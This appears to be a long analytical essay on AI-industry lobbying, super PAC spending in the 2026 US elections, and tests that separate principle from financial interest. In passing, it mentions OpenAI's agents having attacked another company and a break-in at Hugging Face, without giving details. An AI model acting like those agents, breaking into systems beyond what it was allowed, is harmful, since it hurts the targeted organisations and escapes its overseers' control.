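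The argument also supports a strict national law as much as a weak one, since either would end the confusion. The industry's reaction to a strict law is therefore a better guide to what it wants. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the November election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and urged its supporters to build a broad coalition. NDTV Profit pointed out that a determined opponent can stop or weaken a bill in Congress much more easily than its supporters can pass one. A company that wanted no rules at all could therefore call for a national law, help block state laws in the meantime, and never get the national law. But Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after Hochul weakened it, which suggests it will accept at least mild rules.

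### How companies reach policymakers

Wei and colleagues count an outcome as regulatory capture only if industry influence produced it and it goes against the public interest, which excludes lobbying that fails or leads to a good law. In January and February 2024, the lead author held 17 online interviews with American and European experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of them worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. Each expert looked at a table of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most in AI policy.

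| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academia | 10 | Paying for research centres or lending computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials who want to be near "the cool tech CEO" |
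| Donations and gifts | 4 | Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates |

Most of these experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. Some of that influence came from trade associations. One congressional staffer said these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation more warmly in public than in private. They also cite the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that industry had hired 85 percent of the people who lobbied on AI in Washington in 2023.

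The interviews show what well-placed outsiders believed, not how much each channel achieved. They also predate the first large AI super PAC, which is why only four interviewees considered donations important, though a fifth expected them to become so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a newer channel, in which an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most of the 2024 interviewees and calls the companies' control of regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

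One common fear is "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in written public comments to federal agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. In a test set, the model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations that people had marked by hand.

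A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as businesses, which may mean that companies leave legal arguments to their trade associations. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters made 55 percent of all self-citations, and these 38 included more civil society groups than businesses. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as food companies do in public health.

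Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. This is useful evidence against one version of the money explanation, but counting citations is a rough measure. A company can describe its own systems in detail without citing anything, and an official may find that more persuasive than 20 academic papers. The study could not measure effects on the regulators, partly because many proposals had not yet led to a rule. It also covered AI policy in general, not just frontier safety.

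The study's labels for the commenters are less well founded. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen the choices before regulators, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a campaigner can cite laws, research and news articles in support of a single conclusion, and the study did not record which policies the comments supported. Tran and colleagues also suggest that companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" may be a delaying tactic. They are inferring a motive, and low citation counts are weak evidence for it, since a company's lawyers may just be used to citing few sources.

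### The ledger for 2025 and 2026

The political network Leading the Future copied a method that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. As *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes it, donors build up a huge fund, then use it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and reward friends in both parties. According to Stan, Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

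Public First wants stricter rules and was set up to oppose Leading the Future, which had started a few months earlier. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a non-profit related to Public First in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others decided AI policy. Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, but Sledge reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network.

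Build American AI, which is affiliated with Leading the Future, and Innovation Council Action, which Sacks endorsed, are also on Leading the Future's side of the dispute. Both are 501(c)(4) groups, American non-profits that may engage in politics and need not publish their donors. Innovation Council Action said in March 2026 that it would spend $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reported finding no spending by the group in election records. In late April an officer had filed to dissolve the group, then cancelled the filing 11 minutes later. A video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesperson said that earlier reports of the group's spending plans were still accurate.

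The table gives each total with its source and date. The June figures are from OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign filings, as reported by the public radio station WYSU and in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

| Group | Main known donors | Money announced | Money spent | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Over $140 million raised with affiliates (own figure, Axios, April 2026) | $23.5 million (WYSU, June 2026); at least $54 million (NDTV Profit, November 2026) | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called (NDTV Profit) |
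| Build American AI | Need not publish them | Need not publish a running total | Need not publish a running total | Not applicable |
| Innovation Council Action | Need not publish them | $100 million (own figure, Transformer, March 2026) | No election spending on record (Transformer, June 2026) | None on record |
| Public First | Anthropic, through the related non-profit; Amodei | $20 million from Anthropic, not for elections (WYSU, February 2026) | $16.6 million (Michigan Public, June 2026); over $63 million (own figure, NDTV Profit, November 2026) | 10 of 17 (NDTV Profit) |

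These totals measure different things. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million spent by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races, not much more than Public First claims for itself alone. Public First's figure probably includes spending the tracker leaves out.

The filings also do not identify some donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis in The Intercept that found Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this breaks federal disclosure rules. The network did not answer The Intercept's questions.

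Not all political money from AI investors is about AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the whole election cycle, most of it for Republicans. That is more than twice what Stan reports they gave Leading the Future, and people have many reasons to fund a party. Leading the Future, by contrast, helps candidates of both parties, which reportedly annoyed the White House. Transformer writes that some people saw Innovation Council as the solution. If so, Trump's allies and the industry's donors wanted different things from their money, even though both opposed strict AI rules.

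### The defeat of Alex Bores

Sledge reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Stan's figures differ slightly, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

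NDTV Profit wrote that Bores's defeat may have been Leading the Future's most visible achievement. The defeat is poor evidence that money decides elections, because the side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Nobody knows how many votes Bores would have won if neither network had spent anything. The attacks may have caused his defeat, or he may have been heading for a worse one until Public First helped him. Voters also had many other reasons to prefer Lasher, who held a similar position on AI safety.

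A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate and said, "I think they know they were not responsible for it." But the network could also have believed it had won the race and stayed quiet to avoid annoying voters. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." The fight also brought more safety advocates into politics and made some of Leading the Future's donors uneasy.

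Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project says in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that the network's real aim was to "intimidate" other lawmakers into staying away from AI safety. An $8 million attack on one state legislator could do that whether or not it changed the election result, since few legislators could count on Public First to spend $15 million defending them. Election results cannot show whether this worked, and a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record. Better evidence would be legislators dropping planned frontier AI bills in the 2027 state sessions and telling colleagues why. Fiefia, at least, was not deterred. He attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign in Utah and promised to keep working on AI policy in the state senate.

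### The November results

Both networks claimed success in November. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future won a much larger share of its races, but mostly by supporting candidates who were likely to win anyway. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections.

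A high success rate is not evidence of influence, because a group can back candidates who are already likely to win. Suppose, using invented odds, that a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and eight in close races, each with a 40 percent chance. On average, 42 of the 48 would win even if the group's money had no effect, one more than Leading the Future's 41 winners.

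The success rate of political spending also depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. White's *Election results* tracks spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries. Their super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money on primaries, or 91 percent. But 28 percent of the money went to the losing side, because some of their most expensive campaigns failed.

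Leading the Future's most expensive failure was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The loss does not prove that AI money hurts candidates, because Democrats did well across the country and most Republicans in close races lost, whichever of the two AI networks had supported them.

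The advertisements also make a win hard to interpret. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, who won his House primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI, though it referred to technology investment that would "defeat China". Voters who had not heard of the network's AI policy cannot have been voting for it. The network seems to have thought its real cause would win few votes.

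Leading the Future may care less about persuading voters than about being on good terms with whoever wins. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the network spent more on primaries than on the general election because it thought early money did more to shape candidates' approach to AI. Backing candidates for safe seats suits this aim because the winners may vote on AI bills for decades. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 in support from the network. He now says that federal AI law should preserve "American innovation and competitiveness", which is close to the network's position.

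That agreement does not show that the money influenced him, because the network looks for candidates who already agree with it. To measure influence, a researcher would have to compare the statements and votes of members of Congress before and after they received support, and compare those members with similar ones who received none. The new Congress has not yet voted on any AI bill, so nobody can make that comparison for the 2026 money. Some of the network's candidates have already taken positions that its donors dislike.

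### Who spread the September backlash

Companies and donors can also influence debate on social media. Johnston analyzed the backlash to Coxon's resignation, using targeted keyword searches to find more than 10,000 posts, and identified dozens of accounts spreading the message. He listed nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and saying that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

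The accounts included those of Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, Sacks's podcast All-In, and Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes AI regulation and does not publish its donors. The critics with no known ties to the industry included Brian Roemmele; Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger"; and, on the left, Jim Stewartson.

A keyword search for "doomer" or "effective altruism" will find political professionals who repeat a slogan but miss someone who merely writes that Coxon is wrong. Choosing the most active accounts exaggerates the industry's share of the criticism further. If 10,000 people criticised the advocates and only 100 of them had industry ties, but those 100 ran 25 of the 40 busiest accounts, industry would seem to account for most of the criticism in a study of those 40 accounts.

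The nine categories also mix slurs, such as calling someone a cultist, with arguments, such as the claim that liability law is enough. That claim is one of Thierer's main points, and he was making it years before Coxon resigned. Someone who posts it in September 2026 may be following a campaign or may have read Thierer.

Johnston works for a watchdog that criticises AI companies, so he has a professional interest in finding an industry campaign. That doesn't make his counts wrong, and he helped readers judge them by naming critics who did not fit his explanation. He also admits that well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI. But he chose the keywords, accounts and categories himself. A stronger study would take a random sample of all posts about Coxon, have people sort them without knowing who wrote them, and treat posts that supported him the same way. To show coordination,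 it would also need evidence such as shared drafts, payments or identical wording posted within minutes of each other.

His evidence does support the narrower conclusion that organisations with money or power at stake helped to spread the attacks. A White House repost reaches far more people than an ordinary user's post, and the organisations' size and timing probably made the backlash louder.

### Money and conviction

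Donors can spread an opinion without having created it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support academics "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying them to change their minds. This would be cheaper than bribery and more effective, since sincere people argue better. A critic of AI safety may therefore owe his audience, but not his opinion, to industry money. Thierer, for example, published the second edition of his book on permissionless innovation nine years before Leading the Future began.

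It is also hard to separate donors' beliefs from their financial interests. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop AI development, expects AI companies to lobby against any attempt to stop it. He says this is because their leaders usually believe in AI's benefits and also expect enormous personal rewards. Andreessen says that slowing AI causes deaths, and he would lose a great deal of money if it slowed. His $25 million donation shows that he cares about the outcome, but either concern alone would have given him reason to donate that much.

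The motives behind Public First's money are also hard to determine, because campaign filings list the size of a gift but not the reason for it. Michigan Public quotes the view that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Amodei feared superintelligent AI before Anthropic was founded, but the company may still benefit if Congress adopts rules it already follows.

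## Cases that separate principle from interest

A gift like Andreessen's is consistent with both conviction and self-interest, so better evidence of motive comes from cases where a person's principles and interests would lead to different choices.

### Four tests of motive

One test is whether someone held a view before they had a stake in it. If they did, the stake did not produce the view, though it may still explain why they now defend the view more loudly or why they never reconsidered it.

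Another test is whether a person keeps defending a principle after it starts to lose them money, friends or votes. Someone who does probably believes it. The loss has to be large for that person, though, and defending the principle may also gain them something, such as a reputation for honesty.

Comparing people also helps separate principle from interest. Andreessen and Amodei both own large stakes in AI companies but want very different laws, so that shared interest alone doesn't determine their views. When people without a financial interest hold the same view as those who have one, the view can attract support without a financial reward. These comparisons reveal more about a position than about any one person who holds it. Hinton's fears show that a scientist can worry about AI after giving up a job at an AI company, but they don't show why Amodei worries.

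### How far one observation should shift belief

Suppose an executive opposes a safety bill. Call her motive "conviction" if she would oppose it with no money at stake, and "interest" if she would not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the new odds of conviction against interest after an observation *E*:

new odds = old odds × P(*E* if conviction) / P(*E* if interest)

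All the percentages below are invented.

| What the executive does | Chance if conviction | Chance if interest | Belief in conviction, starting from 50% | Belief in conviction, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives money to a super PAC that opposes the bill | 30% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| Turns out to have held the view ten years before she had a stake | 60% | 20% | 75% | 43% |
| Still opposes the bill after lawmakers exempt her company but not its rivals | 80% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
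| Drops her opposition when it starts to cost her customers | 10% | 50% | 17% | 5% |

The gift barely changes the estimate because it would be expected under either motive. Her response to the exemption changes it much more, but an observer who started at 20 percent would still only be at 50 percent.

Observers also have to supply the percentages themselves. An observer who thinks even a selfish executive would keep opposing the bill 60 percent of the time, in case lawmakers later removed the exemption, should raise their belief in her conviction only from 50 to 57 percent. It is also unsafe to treat the table's two most favourable observations as unrelated, which would raise that belief from 50 to 92 percent. An executive who has publicly attacked regulation for ten years might persist whatever her motive, because she would look foolish if she changed sides.

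Many people also have both motives. Suppose an observer considers three explanations for someone's view equally likely: conviction alone, interest alone, or a mixture in which either would have been enough. Suppose also that the chance of finding an early statement of the view is 60 percent under conviction alone or the mixture, and 20 percent under interest alone. Finding such a statement lowers the probability of interest alone from 33 to 14 percent. The other two explanations rise to 43 percent each, so the observer still cannot tell which of them is right.

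### Free markets, states' rights and bailouts

Some free-market writers reject the industry's central demand, a single national law on AI. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* attacked the idea in December 2025, when Trump was preparing his executive order against state laws. The essay borrows the term "regime uncertainty" from the economic historian Robert Higgs, who argued that investment stayed low in the late 1930s because business owners could not predict what the government would do. It also criticises Altman's 2023 proposal to license AI models, noting that the head of a smaller company, Stability AI, warned that such rules would entrench the largest firms.

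The writer's hostility to licensing is evidence of independence from OpenAI, which had proposed it. The essay's rejection of a national law is much weaker evidence of independence from the industry as a whole, although it seems to conflict with the industry's interest. The essay also suggests that Congress could stop states from restricting AI without giving federal agencies any new powers, and most AI companies would gain more from that than from the national law they ask for.

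Federal preemption creates a different conflict for Republicans, whose party has long defended states' rights. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis wanted a state "AI Bill of Rights", but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the state House, resisted. WLRN's *DeSantis and Florida's House Differ on AI Legislation* (2026) reports that Perez said national technology policy was "not something that states should be getting involved in" and that the House stood with the president. A state legislative leader who takes this position gives up some of his power, so institutional interest does not explain it. Perez described AI as a matter of national security, which is a principled reason to prefer federal control. However, he was also siding with Trump and had clashed with DeSantis on many other issues. His position would not have required him to sacrifice a principle if he never cared much about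 states' rights, which is possible.

Safety advocates are flexible about federalism too. Brad Carson, who runs Public First's non-profit arm, has fought preemption, but he told CNBC that it would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington passed a comprehensive law. The content of the rules seems to matter more to him, and to many of his opponents, than which level of government makes them.

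Sacks opposes both bailouts and public ownership of AI companies. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief had raised the idea of a government backstop for the company's borrowing, he wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. His opposition to public ownership is weak evidence of his motives, since a believer in free markets and an investor who wants to keep the profits would both share it. His opposition to bailouts is slightly better evidence of conviction, because a rescue would protect investors from losses. But he gave up little by taking that position, since a rescue would mostly have helped the owners of one very large company, and promising one would have made him unpopular.

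### LeCun's company

LeCun published his doubts in 2019, so they were not caused by the AI company he founded around the end of 2025, when he left Meta, Facebook's parent. Facebook could still have influenced him, because he had worked there since 2013 and it had reasons to dislike restrictions on AI.

He more clearly went against his own interest on a related question. While still at Meta, he said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, even though the company was spending heavily on them. His new company is developing a different kind of AI, so he now profits if he is right about language models. The company gains much less from his opposition to frontier safety laws, since California's and New York's laws exempt low-revenue companies from their main requirements.

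### OpenAI's changes of position

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an American or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). Fortune (2025) quoted him asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

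Commercial interest can explain why Altman wanted licensing in 2023 and no longer wanted it in 2025. In 2023 OpenAI led the field and could expect to obtain a licence more easily than its rivals. By 2025 several competitors had caught up, and waiting for approval could have cost it sales. This explanation is plausible, but his change of position is weak evidence for it, because if he had still wanted licensing, critics could have said that he was still trying to shut out start-ups.

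AI models were far more capable in 2025 than in 2023, so growing evidence of danger cannot explain Altman's change of position. He may have decided the risk was smaller than he had feared, after two years in which widely used models caused no catastrophe. He may also have sincerely changed his mind about China, since DeepSeek had shown in January 2025 how close Chinese companies were. When he rejected prior approval, the senators were asking him how to win the race with China.

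Politics had also changed between 2023, when Democrats controlled the Senate and the White House, and 2025, when Republicans controlled both. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, guessed that Altman was trying to "represent his business and fit in with the vibes". That is probably the best explanation of the 2025 testimony, because both the company's interest and the political mood favoured the change.

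OpenAI's other actions that year were consistent with this. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the company had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Brockman, its president, then helped to fund Leading the Future. OpenAI says that he and his wife acted in a personal capacity and that it has never donated to a super PAC. However, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had advised on setting up the network, and the head of its affiliate Build American AI wrote in a text message in May 2026 that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI and the network both denied any such funding. The message does not prove a payment, but it suggests that people inside the operation saw Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

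The company changed direction again in the spring of 2026. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees objected, and at a tense meeting in May they pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's ties to Leading the Future. The company dropped the liability bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger Illinois bill. On 1 June it said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that no outside political group spoke for it. Two days later OpenAI (2026) endorsed the frontier laws of California and New York along with SB 315, and said it would support preempting such state laws once Congress passed a comprehensive framework.

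Staff pressure probably explains much of this. OpenAI depends on researchers whom its competitors would hire, so it also had a commercial reason to listen to them. The break-in at Hugging Face cannot have been the cause, because it happened in July.

OpenAI went further on 9 September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. He said the company had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

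There had been a jump, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so new evidence explains this change better than it explains the one in 2025. But The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has reason to look responsible after a serious accident. A wish to fit in with the president's mood is a poor explanation this time, since Trump called the push for regulation "treasonous" four days later. A wish to fit in with the voters' mood would explain the change better. But an explanation that can switch from the president to the voters as needed is hard to refute, so it deserves less credit when it fits the facts.

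The details of the new position favour the commercial explanation. Lehane referred readers to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan that OpenAI had published in June. In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that the plan's proposed government evaluator could not block a release. The agency that Altman described in 2023 could have refused a licence. OpenAI was thus supporting regulation again, but without the power that would restrict it most. Lehane did call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and said that OpenAI would accept slower progress if safety required it. Support for a specific bill that let officials halt OpenAI's own models would be much stronger evidence of conviction.

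No single motive explains the whole record, partly because OpenAI's leaders and staff want different things. Its policy can change when the balance of power among them shifts, even if nobody changes their mind.

### Brockman, Conway and Donalds

Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026, but the second half never arrived. That June, Brockman wrote to staff that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The message became public on 30 September. Two days later, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described the pressure on him, drawing on internal Slack messages.

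NDTV Profit reports that the staff's anger came after the Bores race, but Brockman sent his message around 11 June, nearly two weeks before the vote, so Bores's defeat cannot have been the reason for it. The second gift was already late by the end of March, so he may also have had doubts before the meeting in May. In a May interview, he said he disagreed with some of the network's spending.

Brockman said he withdrew because of harm to the company, and he did not say that he had changed his mind about regulation. Withdrawing also saved him $25 million. He was unwilling to keep funding the cause once it angered his staff, which is some evidence against a deep conviction. It is also evidence against simple self-interest in weak regulation, because he still had a large stake in OpenAI. He seems to have judged that keeping the staff's goodwill would help the company more than another gift would.

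Those OpenAI employees provide clearer evidence. OpenAI pays many of its staff partly in shares, which gives them the same kind of financial interest as Brockman. Yet in July a group of these employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future.

Ron Conway, a venture capitalist, was the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named. In October he distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that he regretted having given at all. They suggest that the network had sought donors from both parties and then alienated some with partisan moves. That fits Conway, who started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. Party loyalty is the likelier reason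 he left, since his interest as an investor in AI had not changed and nothing he said suggests that he now wants stricter rules.

The network also reported no new donations from July to September. If fear of regulation had been the donors' only motive, they should have given more as the threat of regulation grew that summer. They may have concluded that their donations were not working or that giving had become embarrassing. The network still had more than $20 million, so they may have thought it had enough.

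Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom Trump supported for governor of Florida, is a test case for whether money determines what a politician says. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him. On 1 June 2026 he said "the states do need to lead" on AI rules (Latin Times, *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI*, 2026), arguing that Congress moves too slowly. This position conflicted with what both Trump and Leading the Future wanted, and Donalds won in November.

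Governors also have more power when states make the rules, so Donalds's principle suited the job he wanted. He was careful to call it a "slight disagreement" with Trump. His case is good evidence that $2 million does not guarantee agreement, but weaker evidence that he would defend state laws if he were still in Congress.

### The same tests for safety advocates

Amodei passes the timing test because he was already worried about superintelligent AI in 2013. Alexander adds evidence from 2017, when Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that might prevent a dangerous race. By his account, Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, Amodei's and Brockman's later political donations fit priorities they held nine years earlier. But Hedley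 was working for Amodei, who disagreed with Brockman in that dispute.

Anthropic's political giving is weaker evidence of principle. Its $20 million gift in February 2026 supported rules that would also bind Anthropic, but the amount was very small for a company valued at about 75,000 times as much when it sold shares in November.

Also in February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. This comes much closer to testing whether the company would act against its own interest, because a pause would have let rivals overtake it, and it dropped the promise before losing that ground. A company sincerely concerned about safety might still have done the same, because if others carried on, a pause by Anthropic alone could leave less careful developers in the lead. That reasoning would also explain why Anthropic was paying to promote rules for all developers while it loosened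 its own.

A company that cared only about winning would give the same explanation. If a sincere company would drop the promise 40 percent of the time and a selfish one 80 percent (both numbers are invented), an observer who began with even odds should put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at one in three. That estimate should rise if Anthropic later delayed a profitable model that its competitors were ready to match.

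Resignations from AI companies are better evidence of conviction. Kokotajlo put $2 million in shares at risk when he left OpenAI, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic. These were large sums for employees, whereas a $20 million gift is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. Both men gained public attention, and Kokotajlo later founded a non-profit, but attention and a non-profit salary are unlikely to have been worth that much to someone who did not believe the warnings.

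Their sacrifices provide little evidence about the sincerity of people who stayed, or of campaigners whose organisations attract more donations when people are more afraid. Some who share Coxon's fears think they can do more good by staying, which is also the better-paid choice. For the campaigners, a good test of their willingness to make sacrifices would be whether they publicly accept evidence that a particular danger is smaller than they had claimed.

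Few opponents of safety rules have had to make a comparable sacrifice. Someone who thinks AI is safe can take a well-paid job at an AI company without violating their principles, so they seldom have a reason to resign and give up shares. The lack of such resignations is poor evidence that opponents are less sincere. More informative cases would be investors who fought a law that protected their own companies from competition, or think tanks that lost a major donor because they refused to support preemption.

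## Whether party, ideology or religion predicts opposition

Tests based on sacrifice work only for people with something to lose. Most voters have no large stake in an AI company and don't work for a safety group, so money explains little of what they think about AI. If free-market beliefs, party loyalty or religious faith leads people to oppose safety rules, surveys of voters should show it.

### Left and right in seven countries

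In the largest recent test, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People rated how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

Lundgren and Tallberg classified each person as left, centre or right using three questions about income equality, public or private ownership, and the responsibilities of government. Their scale therefore measures economic beliefs, which should matter most if people oppose regulation on free-market grounds. The table shows the estimated change in support for regulation associated with each characteristic, holding the others constant. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard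 errors.

| Comparison | Change in support, on the 7-point scale | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Right instead of centre | −0.04 | −0.18 to 0.09 |
| Left instead of centre | +0.09 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Sees AI mainly as a risk instead of an opportunity | +0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| High instead of low trust in technology firms | +0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| High instead of low trust in government | +0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
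| Aged 65 or over instead of 18 to 34 | +0.60 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

Economic ideology made almost no difference to people's willingness to regulate, while seeing AI as a risk made a large difference. The published table marks trust in technology firms as statistically significant, but according to the paper's text, the estimate falls just short of the usual 5 percent threshold. Either way, people who trusted the firms were no less willing to regulate them.

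This is good evidence that the right does not reject AI regulation everywhere, but weaker evidence about views of American frontier AI laws. The question does not mention safety, cost or who would write the rules, so someone who wants a law against fake videos and someone who wants a worldwide halt could both answer 7.

Combining seven countries could also hide an American effect. Americans made up 14 percent of the sample. If right-wing Americans scored half a point lower than centrists and ideology had no effect anywhere else, the combined figure would be about −0.07, well within the range in the table.

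The estimate also holds perceived risk constant, so it leaves out any effect ideology has through beliefs about danger. If people on the right were ten percentage points less likely to see AI as a risk, and more likely to see it as an opportunity, their average support would be about 0.06 points lower, but that difference would appear in the table as an effect of perceived risk.

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and had to choose one from each pair. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They preferred governments to firms, and international to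 national rules, by only about 3 points each.

The researchers had predicted that the left would prefer government rules more strongly than the right, but the difference was modest. They also asked people whether their country should help solve global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who said no chose international rules about as often as national ones. If Thiel's fear of global control were common, these people would probably have avoided the international proposals.

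### Party and faith in the United States

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Their sample matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race, though it came from a commercial panel. They measured concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, support for developing it further, and beliefs about whether its benefits outweigh its risks and whether its effects will be good or bad.

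Party predicted none of the four outcomes at the 5 percent threshold. On the 7-point concern scale, Republicans scored 0.03 points higher than people who belonged to neither party, and Democrats 0.01 points lower. Women, by comparison, scored 0.27 points higher than men. Earlier research had suggested that conservatives might be more wary of AI than others, whereas the party explanation of opposition to safety rules implies the opposite.

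Religious people were more concerned about AI. Each step up a 7-point religiosity scale was associated with 0.08 points more concern, or about half a point between the least and most religious. Religiosity had no clear relationship with the other three attitudes. The eight outcomes included faked election material, robots that teach small children and machines that become conscious, so the extra concern may have more to do with human relationships and the soul than with catastrophe. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that faith makes ordinary Americans relaxed about AI. The survey had no questions about the Antichrist or the end times, so it cannot test Thiel's argument.

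Palm and colleagues did not ask whether the government should regulate AI. They also controlled for two beliefs through which party might affect opinion: that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, and that Silicon Valley's innovators should have the freedom to innovate while planning for side effects. People who agreed with the second belief were clearly more supportive of developing AI. If Republicans agreed with it more often, the analysis would attribute the resulting difference in support to the belief rather than to party.

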